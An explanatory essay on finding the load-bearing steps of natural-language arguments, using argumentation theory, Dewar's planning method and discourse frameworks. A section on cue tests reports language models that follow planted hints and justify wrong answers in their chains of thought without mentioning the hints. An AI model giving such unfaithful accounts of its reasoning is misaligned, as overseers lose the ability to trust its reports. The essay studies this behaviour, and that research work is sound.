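# Finding the load-bearing steps in natural-language reasoning outside mathematics and code

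## What it means for a step to carry a conclusion

An argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, offer support for another, the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines the word in much the same way and allows for support of different strengths. Premises may guarantee a conclusion, make it more probable, or only make it more acceptable.

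Most written arguments contain more than premises and a conclusion. A letter to a newspaper or a doctor's report also includes background, repetition, and replies to objections the writer expects. A step is any sentence or clause that works as one unit of reasoning, and the load-bearing steps are the ones the conclusion depends on. The following argument about a school timetable is short enough to analyze completely, and it serves as the example throughout.

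(1) The school has started at eight since 1974.
(2) A survey found that pupils sleep 6.4 hours on school nights.
(3) 81% of pupils answered the survey.
(4) Teenagers who sleep under eight hours learn less.
(5) When nearby schools moved their start to nine, pupils slept longer.
(6) A later bus run would save money.
(7) Parents who start work early can use the breakfast room.
(8) So school should start at nine.

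Step 8 is the conclusion, and the other seven steps all look relevant on a quick read. But step 1 could be wrong by a decade without giving anyone a reason to change their mind about step 8. If step 5 were wrong, and pupils at the nearby schools had gone to bed later, that would seriously weaken the argument from sleep.

Language models often write arguments like this one before they give an answer, and researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The model writes that it needs the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30. These steps look like a record of how the model arrived at 30, and they are faithful to the degree that they reflect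 what actually produced that answer. Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and get the relations between them right, though it can leave out the fine detail of the computation.

### Why proofs and programs are easier

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and give it to a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects it. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the textbook for the proof checker Lean, requires an author to justify each inference and each line of a calculation from earlier definitions and theorems, down to the axioms. If someone deletes a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main one, Lean rejects the proof if it used that lemma and otherwise still accepts it. An author can type "sorry" in place of an unfilled gap, and Lean then issues a warning. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* gives a command that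 shows whether a theorem depends on such a gap.

Even with this check, someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what its author intended, as the Lean reference manual notes. A rejection also shows only that this particular proof needed the lemma; another proof of the same theorem might not need it. Still, the check gives a definite answer about whether this proof depends on the lemma. A programmer can do a rougher version of the check by deleting a line and seeing whether the program's output changes, at least for the inputs somebody thought to try.

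Nothing like this exists for the school argument. If someone deletes step 5, the remaining sentences still read smoothly and no error message appears. The lack of a formal language is only part of the reason. Most everyday arguments are also defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat them even when every premise is true. In a deductively valid argument, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, and no further premise can undo the guarantee. A reader of the school argument could accept steps 2 to 7 and still reject step 8 on learning that a nine o'clock start would leave the youngest pupils waiting alone at the gate. Since the support was never complete, losing a step usually weakens it by some amount, and people have to judge whether what remains is enough.

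Mathematics in ordinary prose only partly avoids this problem. A reader can often check each line and the final number, but a correct final number doesn't show that the lines above it are correct. Barez and colleagues describe findings by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues that models working on hard competition problems sometimes wrote nonsensical simplifications and then gave the correct solution. A model may also calculate a triangle's longest side as 16, then a few lines later add 13 to the other two sides without comment and get the correct perimeter, so the 16 in the earlier step did not produce the answer.

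### Dewar's load-bearing assumptions

James Dewar, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, borrowed the term "load-bearing" from building, where a load-bearing wall holds up what is above it, and applied it to planning. Around 1990, he and others at RAND were helping the US Army with long-range plans, and they wanted a way to find the assumptions that a plan relied on, including those nobody had written down. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption "important" if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in what the organization does or plans to do.

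Surprisingly, the Army's assumption that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations failed the test. The Army had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for this, but fighting alone would not have changed its operations. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective passed easily, because without it the whole concept was in serious difficulty.

Dewar's 2002 book on the same method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, changed the word to "load-bearing", for assumptions "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". Dewar's example is a plan for a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The assumption that the guest is free on Friday is load-bearing. How vulnerable it is, meaning how easily events could overturn it, is a separate question. It is very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but hardly at all if it is for a spouse's birthday. The planner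 may also be assuming, without noticing, that the guest likes seafood.

In arguments too, a step's load is different from its vulnerability. Step 4 may carry a great deal even if it is the best-established sentence in the school argument, while step 1 may be false and carry nothing. A critic who looks for the weakest claim will therefore often find one that doesn't affect the conclusion.

Arguments support their conclusions well or badly, rather than succeeding or failing as plans do, so a step in an argument is load-bearing if the conclusion would be unsupported without it. Dewar's early test also involves working out what follows if an assumption is false. Reversing a step in this way can give a different result from removing it, as if nobody had stated it.

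The older terms "necessary" and "sufficient" make the idea more exact. One thing is necessary for another if the second cannot hold without the first, and sufficient if the first is enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary for human life. Being born within the sound of Bow Bells is, by tradition, both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. In an argument, a step is necessary if the conclusion fails without it, and a set of steps is sufficient if it is enough by itself to establish the conclusion.

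Step 5 is necessary to the argument from sleep, since nothing else in the text connects a later start with longer sleep. It is far from sufficient, because a reader also needs some reason to think that these pupils are short of sleep and that the shortage harms them. Step 5 may not be necessary to the conclusion itself, because step 6 offers a saving on buses that is unrelated to sleep. A large enough saving might justify the move on its own, but the text gives no figure.

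Testing whether each step is necessary can also mislead when an argument has more support than it needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the centre that could hold it up alone. The table still stands if only the centre leg or only the corner legs are removed. Someone who removed one support at a time, and put each back before trying the next, would conclude that nothing was holding the table up.

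### Support role and causal role

A step's support role is what it contributes to the case for the conclusion in the argument as written, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the argument. If a language model wrote it, the step may also have a causal role, which is its effect on the model's answer. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for people, between having a good reason for a belief and holding the belief for that reason.

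The philosopher Keith Lehrer published a case in 1971 that separates the two completely. A lawyer has a client who, on all the evidence, committed seven murders, and everyone believes the client committed an eighth as well. The lawyer is superstitious and consults the cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth, and the lawyer believes them. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a very complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent of that murder. The lawyer can see that the reasoning is good, but wants so strongly to believe that the killer of all eight has been found that only faith in the cards, and never the reasoning alone, could have changed the lawyer's mind.

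So the complicated reasoning supports the belief and did not cause it, while the cards caused the belief and do not support it.

Lehrer wanted the case to prove the stronger claim that the lawyer's belief is justified by reasoning that did not cause it. Alvin Goldman was unconvinced, and thought that someone who goes entirely by the cards does not know the client is innocent. Marshall Swain tried to keep a causal link by arguing that the reasoning would have caused the belief if the cards had not. The three disagree about what it takes to hold a belief on the basis of a reason, but they can all agree on which consideration supports the client's innocence and which one caused the belief. A check of faithfulness needs only that much.

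A model could be in the lawyer's position. Someone could ask it when the school should start and mention that the head teacher favours nine. The model writes steps 1 to 7 and answers nine. If it would have answered nine whatever steps it wrote, step 5 supports the answer but didn't help produce it. Step 1 supports nothing, but the words "since 1974" might conceivably lead a model to treat the timetable as out of date. Careful reading will settle what each step supports, or at least narrow the disagreement, but finding out how each step affected the answer requires experiments on the model.

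Even then, the result depends on what the experimenter compares. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measures a step by how much it changes the probability that the model will reach a given answer. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a model working through a logical expression that is well within its abilities. A step that evaluates one part of the expression is logically necessary, and the model might have gone wrong if it had written something substantially different there. But the step scores zero, because the model was already going to get the right answer from that point.

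### What cue tests found

Much research now assumes that written reasoning plays a causal role. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that involve chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the central claims depended on the chain of thought reflecting what the model that wrote it had computed. They call such uses "load-bearing", much as Dewar would. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 used chains of thought this way.

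The best-known evidence against assuming that a model's stated steps carry its conclusion comes from cue tests. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes how they work. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and then asks again with a hint in front, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is some other option. If the model switches to that option, the hint evidently had an effect, and if the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

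Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an early version in 2023. Barez and colleagues report that Turpin's team arranged the options in the prompt so the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put suggested answers in the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

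Later models behaved similarly on medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a hint pointed to a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases. The researchers searched for mentions by matching text patterns, so they could have missed subtle acknowledgements.

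Measured acknowledgement rates depend heavily on what counts as a mention. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates from 35.5% to 79.4% depending on the kind of hint, with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge. For hints that invited the model to be sycophantic, the judge found acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while an automated pipeline found it in 97.3%. A single percentage from a test like this is therefore not very reliable.

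Researchers also disagree about what it means when a chain of thought omits a hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that any account in words has to leave things out, so a missing hint may only show that the account is incomplete. They had models answer the same hinted question many times. With the professor hint, one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, had close to a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. This is decent evidence that some omissions come from selecting what to include, but it is less useful to a reader who has only one answer and a chain of thought that doesn't mention the professor.

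Their other finding bears more directly on individual steps. Hints that never appeared in the chain of thought still affected the answer partly through it, by changing what the model wrote. So if the response in the school case doesn't mention the head teacher, a cue test marks the whole response as unfaithful, but step 5 or step 6 may still have helped produce the answer. The test cannot show which of them did, if either, because it gives a single verdict for all the steps.

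Steps in the same response can differ greatly in how much they affect its conclusion. Du and colleagues found two places in a geometry solution where a model checked its work, in sentences that sound almost alike. In one, it checked for an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. In the other, it checked the coordinates of a point and found a wrong sign, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

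They then applied the same measurement to a cue test on everyday moral judgements, using 100 accounts of personal conflicts whose writers were in the wrong by strong community consensus. The cue suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, and it raised the share of responses in which a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, took that view from 37% to 95%. At least one step durably shifted the probability of the final answer by ten percentage points or more in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. In most responses with the cue, the answer was almost settled before the reasoning began. Even a sentence that openly mentioned the cue made no difference to the answer, though it would be enough for the response to pass the usual test.

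## Dividing the text into steps and adding the unstated ones

Researchers must decide where a step begins and ends before they can measure how much it matters. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save computation, finds no agreed definition of a step and lists four main methods from earlier research. Some researchers cut the text at every sentence or token (a word or piece of a word), and others at paragraph breaks. Others have the model insert markers as it writes, or ask a model to divide the finished text.

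People who study human arguments often use the argumentative discourse unit instead, a stretch of text that plays one part in an argument, such as giving a reason or raising an objection. It can be shorter or longer than a sentence.

### Choosing a unit

The choice affects which step looks important. Suppose the writer had squeezed most of the school argument into one sentence:

> A survey that 81% of pupils answered found that they sleep 6.4 hours on school nights, and teenagers who sleep under eight hours learn less, so school, which has started at eight since 1974, should start at nine.

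| Unit | Pieces | What looks important |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | The sentence and its neighbours together | The whole argument |
| Sentence | One | Everything in the sentence, including 1974 |
| Clause | Seven | "Teenagers learn less", which the writer never claimed |
| Argumentative discourse unit | Five | The survey result, and the link between sleep and learning |

Deleting this sentence removes the date, the evidence and the conclusion together, so the date gets the same score as the evidence. Splitting at every clause causes a different problem, because it separates "who sleep under eight hours" from the teenagers it describes, and the writer means only those teenagers. The five units in the last row are steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 of the original list.

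Sentences that make an argument often contain words that aren't part of it. For *Fine-Grained Argument Unit Recognition and Classification* (2019), annotators labelled 8,000 sentences word by word. They found arguments in 4,500 of them, sometimes as many as five in one sentence, but about 30% of the words in those sentences belonged to no argument.

Most researchers divide chains of thought into steps at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). This method takes little work and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it can split a list of cases or a long calculation. *Reasoning Jury* therefore counts a blank line as a boundary only if it follows the end of a sentence. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also uses blank lines, though it notes that few researchers have tested whether these lines fall in sensible places.

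*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that 82.2% of paragraphs in its collection of chains of thought contained one kind of mental process, such as deriving a result or organizing information, and nearly all the rest contained two. In a sample of 100 chains, dividing the text into sentences instead of paragraphs raised the share of single-process units from 73.2% to 89.0% and the average number of units per chain from about 112 to 182. The overall mix of processes hardly changed, so paragraphs are good enough for counting how often models use each process. They are less suitable for finding load-bearing steps, because two processes in the same paragraph share a single score. Dividing by sentence reduces this problem but still left 11% of units mixed.

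Limits on computation can also lead researchers to use larger units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) limits each chain to 100 steps by merging neighbouring steps, so a chain of 140 steps has 40 merged pairs. If one of those pairs joins a decisive correction to a remark like "let me think", researchers can't tell from the result which of the two mattered.

### A rule for splitting sentences

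Some recent instructions define a step by what it does. *AbductionBench* (2026) asks a model to treat each "inferential move" as a step and to start a new one when the reasoning begins doing something different. If the steps are already numbered, the model has to keep that numbering. *StepWiser* (2025) asks for chunks that each serve one clear objective. A new chunk starts, for example, when the reasoning turns from solving for a variable to verifying the answer. Neither paper gives much guidance on sentences whose clauses serve different purposes.

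Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, had annotators label whole sentences by default. The annotators labeled smaller units only when a sentence contained more than one part of an argument, or when the software had misplaced a sentence boundary. A more specific rule is to split a sentence if a reader could reject one clause and keep the other, and if losing the first would affect the argument differently from losing the second, but to leave it whole if splitting it would change the writer's meaning.

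By this rule the survey result and its response rate are separate steps. A reader who doubts the 81% can still believe the 6.4 hours, though with less confidence. Step 5, "When nearby schools moved their start to nine, pupils slept longer", stays whole even though it has two clauses. Both clauses could be true without being connected, and the argument depends on the connection. Conditions, comparisons and causal claims usually have to stay whole for the same reason.

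Each piece should then make sense by itself, which may mean replacing "they" with "the pupils". It helps to keep the original wording next to the edited version, because an experiment on a model has to delete or change the words the model wrote. Dividing the text should come before any testing, so nobody moves a boundary to get a cleaner result. Careful annotators will still disagree about some boundaries.

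### Toulmin's parts and the missing warrant

Dividing a text into steps finds only the steps that someone wrote down. An argument that leaves out a premise or its conclusion is an enthymeme, and most everyday arguments are enthymemes. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, give the example of someone who says that the weather report predicts rain, so you should take an umbrella. The missing premise is that if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. Hitchcock (1985), in *Enthymematic Arguments*, notes that theorists keep finding that most arguers leave out the assumption connecting their premises to their conclusion.

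The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave this assumption a name in 1958, the warrant, and made it one of six parts of an argument. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, illustrate the parts with a city that is considering protected bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add them, and the grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer cyclist injuries. The warrant is that safer infrastructure reduces the risk of crashes. Safety studies are backing, because they support the warrant and not the claim directly. Applied to the school argument, the six parts look like this:

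| Part | What it does | In the school argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States what the arguer wants others to accept | Step 8 |
| Grounds | Give evidence for the claim | Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 |
| Warrant | Makes the evidence count towards the claim | Unstated: a school should do what helps learning when the cost is small |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | None |
| Qualifier | Limits the claim's strength or scope | None; "for older pupils" would be one |
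| Rebuttal | States when the claim may fail | None, though step 7 answers one |

Steps 1 and 3 don't fit in the table. Step 1 is background, and step 3 supports step 2, whereas Toulmin's backing has to support the warrant. Step 4 could go in either the grounds row or the warrant row. It is evidence for a nine o'clock start, but it is also the rule that lets a reader infer "these pupils are learning less than they could" from "these pupils sleep 6.4 hours". Which row a sentence belongs in depends on which inference the reader is looking at, and critics have complained for decades that Toulmin's definitions don't settle such cases.

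Habernal and Gurevych ran into these problems when they tried Toulmin's model on 40 comments and forum posts about education. The writers "almost never stated" a warrant, so the researchers dropped it from their scheme. They added refutation, a part for replies to an objection, but annotators could use it only if the objection was in the text. Step 7 answers a worry about parents who start work early, but the writer never states that worry, so the step would get no refutation label.

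The school argument depends much more on the warrant than on step 7. A governor might accept every figure about sleep but think that school hours should follow parents' working hours, whatever the effect on learning. For that governor, steps 2 to 5 don't support step 8. Step 7 looks like a practical detail until the warrant is stated. The warrant applies only "when the cost is small", and steps 6 and 7 are the only evidence about cost.

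So the argument from sleep depends on an unstated premise that all the sleep evidence needs. Any test that deletes written sentences one at a time would rank steps 1 to 7 against each other but miss this warrant, because readers would supply it every time. The only way to test the warrant is to write it down and then ask what happens to the conclusion if the warrant is false.

### Which premise to supply

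Writing down an unstated premise is hard because many different premises would fill the gap. Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Robert Ennis between "used" and "needed" assumptions. A used assumption is one the arguer relied on, and we find it by asking what best explains their words, given what we know about the arguer. A needed assumption is one the argument requires to be as strong as possible, whatever the arguer was thinking.

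For used assumptions, the rule is to supply what the author would accept. In the school argument, the author might care about pupils' health for its own sake, but step 4 mentions learning, which is fairly good evidence that the intended warrant is also about learning. It's better to ask the author if they are available.

A popular rule for needed assumptions is to add the weakest premise that makes the inference work. One claim is logically weaker than another if it follows from the other but doesn't imply it. Burke shows that this rule always picks a premise of the form "If the stated premises are true, then the conclusion is true". In the school argument, it would be "If steps 1 to 7 are true, school should start at nine". Any other premise that made the argument valid would imply this one, so no other candidate can be more plausible on reflection. But this premise is useless for finding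 out what the argument depends on, because judging whether it is true is the same task as judging the original inference.

Hitchcock's answer is to generalize. According to a summary of a later chapter with the same title, *Enthymematic Arguments*, a person who gives an enthymeme assumes a general rule, formed by widening the terms that the argument repeats. For example, "this school" becomes "any school with these features". A general rule is easier to examine because a critic can look for schools where it fails.

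But the same widening can lead an analyst to attribute to someone a claim they don't believe. Levi (1995), in *The Case of the Missing Premise*, discusses a filler of this kind for an argument from a confession: "Anyone who confesses to a crime is guilty." Someone can reasonably treat a confession as evidence of guilt without believing that it always proves guilt. In the school case, a careless analyst might supply "A school should do whatever helps learning" and then correctly object that this would justify lessons on Sundays, which refutes only the premise the analyst invented.

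Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, blames much of this on deductivism, the view that a good argument's premises must guarantee its conclusion. A deductivist has to keep adding premises until they do. Govier tried this on a short passage by Toulmin and June Goodfield about common sense in Voltaire's time, and found that two simple inferences would need seven or more extra premises. The expanded argument may be clear and valid but still misrepresent what the writer argued. Lewis Carroll had already shown that the process need never end. In Carroll's dialogue, a tortoise accepts A, B and "if A and B, then Z", but refuses to accept Z until Achilles adds a premise saying that Z follows from these three. The tortoise then asks for another premise.

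Hitchcock later took a more radical view, in a passage that appears in *The Problem of Missing Premises*. When people reason in ways that aren't logically compelling, they have no sense of having left out a premise, so perhaps no premise was missing. This is a reason for caution about language models too, since a model could go from evidence about sleep to a recommendation without anything inside it that corresponds to a stated warrant.

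Burke's policy is to add a premise only if the analyst accepts it, as a way of explaining why the inference is good. If the analyst can't find an acceptable premise, they should criticize the inference and add nothing. This is sensible for deciding whether an argument is good. But when the goal is to find load-bearing steps, a doubtful warrant may be what the conclusion depends on, so it seems best to add it anyway, mark it as supplied, and put a narrower version beside it. If an objection defeats only the broad version, the argument may still hold.

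### What language models add

Language models can now write missing premises in large numbers. Feng and Hunter gave DeepSeek v3.2 pairs of statements from a collection of 112 short argumentative texts. They told the model whether the first statement supported or contradicted the second, and asked it for the premises in between. Software then translated the statements and premises into logical formulas, and classified the relation from these formulas as support, contradiction or neither. Its accuracy was 42.6% with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with a chain of four, compared with about a third for guessing.

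The gain is real, but the model already had the conclusion when it supplied the missing steps. To connect the premise that landfills smell to the claim that they are a bad way to handle trash, it first added "Odor is a negative environmental impact." When the researchers asked for a longer chain, it added steps about poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution and damage to human health. The original writer may simply have disliked the smell. A fluent chain between two statements is therefore weak evidence that the arguer reasoned that way.

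*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding system. A language model rewrites an argument as a list of stated and unstated premises with a conclusion, then translates the list into formal logic. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, checks whether the conclusion follows. A language model also checks whether the rewritten version is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If either check fails, the system tries again.

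They ran it on 3,175 arguments from debating handbooks, a *New York Times* column and other sources. Language models had written many of the arguments. The average reconstruction had about eight premises. GPT-5.2 classified 41% of the premises as implicit, and the share was higher for most of the human-written sources than for the generated arguments. If that classification is about right, a method that uses only the written sentences could miss two premises in five.

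All the system's reconstructions were valid, compared with 80.8% for the best model that worked from a prompt alone. The system's perfect score is unsurprising because it keeps revising until the solver accepts the result. A language model also judged which of two reconstructions was more faithful to the original text, and it preferred the same prompted model's version to the system's in 48.8% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A human expert agreed with 89.2% of a sample of 120 such judgements.

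Ryu and colleagues go beyond labelling. Their solver deletes any premise that no valid proof of the conclusion uses. An earlier version of the system had left such premises in 32.2% of its reconstructions. But for arguments that don't guarantee their conclusions, the system adds Burke's weakest premise, "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." The proof then needs every premise the language model puts in the "if" clause. The solver will keep step 1 if that clause includes the 1974 start time and delete it otherwise. So for everyday arguments, the language model's choice of premises mostly determines which steps the solver keeps. The solver also keeps every premise that appears in any valid proof, so if two reasons are each enough to prove the conclusion, it keeps both.

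*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026), a different project from *TRACES*, only labels the parts. Kim and Yang trained a small classifier on about 100,000 sentences of model reasoning that GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had labelled. It gives each sentence one or more of eight labels: Toulmin's six, plus "monitoring" and "evaluation" for sentences in which the model tracks or assesses its own reasoning. Measured against human researchers' labels, the classifier did worst on warrants, with an F1 score of 0.547, compared with 0.821 for qualifiers. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

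The TRACE score is 0.7 times a measure of how well each sentence's labels fit an approved combination, plus 0.3 times a measure of how well one sentence follows another. In the second measure, going from evidence to a claim counts as good and going from monitoring to a qualifier counts as bad. Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.74, while the length of the reasoning had almost no correlation with it. Adding the score to the training reward raised a small model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.7%.

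This is a surprisingly strong result for a method that doesn't check whether anything is true. But the correlation compares averages over whole benchmarks, and the difference in score between right and wrong answers was small. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.071 in the natural sciences and 0.038 in business, economics and law, where informal argument matters more. The score also doesn't depend on whether the evidence is relevant to the claim. If the classifier labels step 1 as evidence, which seems likely for a plain statement of fact, that step gets the same credit as step 5. TRACE can show that a chain of thought has the usual parts of an argument in a sensible order, but not which parts the conclusion depends on.

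Vink and colleagues come closest to testing dependence. Their system, GroundWork, extracts Toulmin's parts from a set of documents and displays them as an editable network. The user can "set aside" a piece of evidence, and a language model then reassesses how well the claim stands without it.

In one GroundWork example, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and GroundWork finds 16 pieces of support and four against. Twelve of the 16 come from studies in mice. The support therefore depends on the warrant that a drug that works in mice can be expected to work in people, which none of the six papers states. GroundWork adds this warrant, marks it as inferred, and lets the researcher set it aside like any other part of the argument. In the trial with patients, 27.7% responded to the combination that included the drug, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone.

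Vink and colleagues built this example to show what GroundWork can do. In their user study, they gave guided demonstrations to only four professionals and did not compare GroundWork with other tools. The lawyer among them pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs lower-court cases, which a count of supporting items would not reflect. The verdict after something is set aside also comes from a language model, so it is only that model's assessment of what the remaining evidence supports.

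## What discourse relations show about the links between steps

A numbered list of steps leaves out how the steps are connected. In the school argument, step 3 (81% of pupils answered the survey) matters to step 8 only because it makes step 2 (pupils sleep 6.4 hours) more credible. Linguists call a connection between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or evidence, a discourse relation. If annotators could label every relation in an argument, they might be able to pick out the load-bearing steps from the labels alone.

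Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) and the Penn Discourse Treebank are the two most widely used frameworks for describing discourse relations, according to *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim, 2025).

### Rhetorical Structure Theory

William Mann, Sandra Thompson and Christian Matthiessen started work on RST in about 1983 at the University of Southern California. They wanted to program a computer to write, but according to the RST site's *Intro to RST*, no existing theory described the organization of texts in enough detail to guide them.

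An analyst divides the text into units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units into larger and larger spans until one tree covers the whole text. Most relations in the tree connect a more central span, the nucleus, with a more peripheral one, the satellite. *Rhetorical Structure Theory and Text Analysis* (Mann, Matthiessen and Thompson, 1989) defines each relation partly by its intended effect on a reader. In the Evidence relation, for example, the reader might not believe the nucleus as firmly as the writer would like, but will find the satellite credible. Understanding the satellite then makes the reader believe the nucleus more.

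Their example is a letter to the computer magazine *BYTE* about a program for calculating income tax. The nucleus is the writer's claim that the program "really works". The satellite is the next sentence, where the writer reports entering a year's figures and getting a result that matched a hand calculation to the penny. No "because" or "so" connects the two sentences, so the analyst has to judge what the writer was probably trying to do. Mann and colleagues accept that such judgements are subjective and that a text can have more than one reasonable tree.

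One reasonable tree for the school argument has these relations:

| Satellite | Relation | Nucleus |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (eight o'clock since 1974) | Background | Step 8 |
| Step 3 (response rate) | Evidence | Step 2 |
| Steps 2 to 5 together (sleep) | Evidence | Step 8 |
| Step 6 (bus savings) | Evidence | Step 8 |
| Step 7 (breakfast room) | Evidence, for want of anything better | Step 8 |

Step 8 is a recommendation, but Evidence can still apply to it. The RST site's *Relation Definitions* uses Evidence for a letter arguing that a campaigning organization shouldn't take up every popular issue, because doing so uses scarce resources on work that better-funded groups are already doing.

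Inside the span about sleep, steps 2, 4 and 5 have equal status. RST's relation for this is Joint, which has several nuclei and no conditions, so an analyst could also use it for three unrelated remarks. The tree groups the steps about sleep but doesn't record that each needs the others.

### The Penn Discourse Treebank

The Penn Discourse Treebank is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators labelled relations between pairs of text spans. The annotation has no nuclei, and the pairs don't have to form a tree. Some relations are explicit, marked by a connective such as "but" or "because". Others are implicit, and a reader infers them between neighbouring sentences that no connective links.

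Turk and colleagues describe three levels of labels in version 3.0. The top level has four broad labels: Temporal, Contingency, Comparison and Expansion. The middle level has 22, and two of them are particularly useful for analyzing arguments. Cause applies when one event brings about another, as when icy roads lead to an accident. Cause+Belief applies when something is a reason to believe a claim, as when footprints in the snow lead someone to conclude that a person has been there.

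Annotated in this way, the second half of the school argument might look like this:

| Pair of spans | Connective | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| "nearby schools moved their start to nine" and "pupils slept longer" | "When" | Asynchronous (one event after another), perhaps also Cause |
| Steps 5 and 6 | None; a reader could supply "also" | Conjunction |
| Steps 6 and 7 | None; a reader could supply "and" | Conjunction |
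| The preceding reasons and step 8 | "So" | Cause+Belief |

The last row is helpful because it identifies the conclusion and shows that the writer is offering reasons for it. The first row is less helpful because "when" gives only the order of events, not the causal link. A reader can't learn from the two Conjunction labels what steps 5, 6 and 7 contribute to step 8.

A causal label also doesn't mean that the reason is good. Turk and colleagues give the example of a writer who blames hurricane damage in New Orleans on the immorality of its residents. The correct label is Cause, because the writer asserts a causal relation. They also compared discourse labels with persuasion techniques in news texts and found that Cause was associated with loaded language in all five versions of their dataset.

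Language models had trouble with these labels when Turk and colleagues tested them. On 126 examples from the treebank's manual, the best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an average F1 score of 0.35. The score rose to 0.74 when the researchers combined the nine best pairings of model and prompt and counted only the examples on which all nine agreed. But all nine agreed on only 204 of the 2,064 news passages the researchers wanted to label. These are old models, and current ones probably do better.

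### Whether the nucleus is the load-bearing step

RST seems to offer a simple rule for finding load-bearing steps, which is to keep the nuclei and discard the satellites. Mann and colleagues encourage this reading by calling the nucleus in relations like Evidence "essential" and the satellite inessential. They write that the satellite "supports the nucleus, but does not contribute to it".

But the rule fails on Evidence, the relation that matters most, because the claim is always the nucleus and the evidence is always the satellite. Deleting every satellite therefore removes everything that supports the conclusion. It reduces the school argument to "School should start at nine" and the *BYTE* letter to the claim that the program works.

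Reversing the rule doesn't work either, because step 1 is also a satellite and the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The type of relation is a better guide to which steps are load-bearing than position in the tree. Evidence satellites are good candidates, while Background and Restatement satellites usually aren't. Condition satellites need more care. If step 8 had ended with "if the bus company agrees", deleting that satellite would make a conditional recommendation unconditional.

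Some relation names are misleading. A Justify satellite is meant to make the reader more willing to let the writer speak, although its name suggests a reason to believe something. The RST site's example is "Let's be clear", which no conclusion depends on. Elaboration, which adds detail, can overlap with Evidence. The 81% in step 3 is a detail about the survey and also a reason to trust it, so its label depends on which purpose the analyst thinks the writer had.

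A step can also be a nucleus in one relation and part of a satellite in another, so whether it counts as a nucleus depends on the relation. For example, step 2 is the nucleus for step 3, but both belong to the span about sleep, which is a satellite of step 8.

*A Problem for RST* (Moore and Pollack, 1992) describes a deeper difficulty. Two relations can hold between the same two sentences, but the analyst is expected to choose one. In the paper's example, a speaker asks someone to come home by five and adds that the two of them can then get to the hardware store before it closes. As a description of events, coming home is a condition for the trip, so the trip is the nucleus. But perhaps the speaker is planning a surprise party and mentions the store only to get the other person home. Then coming home is the nucleus, and the trip is a satellite that motivates it.

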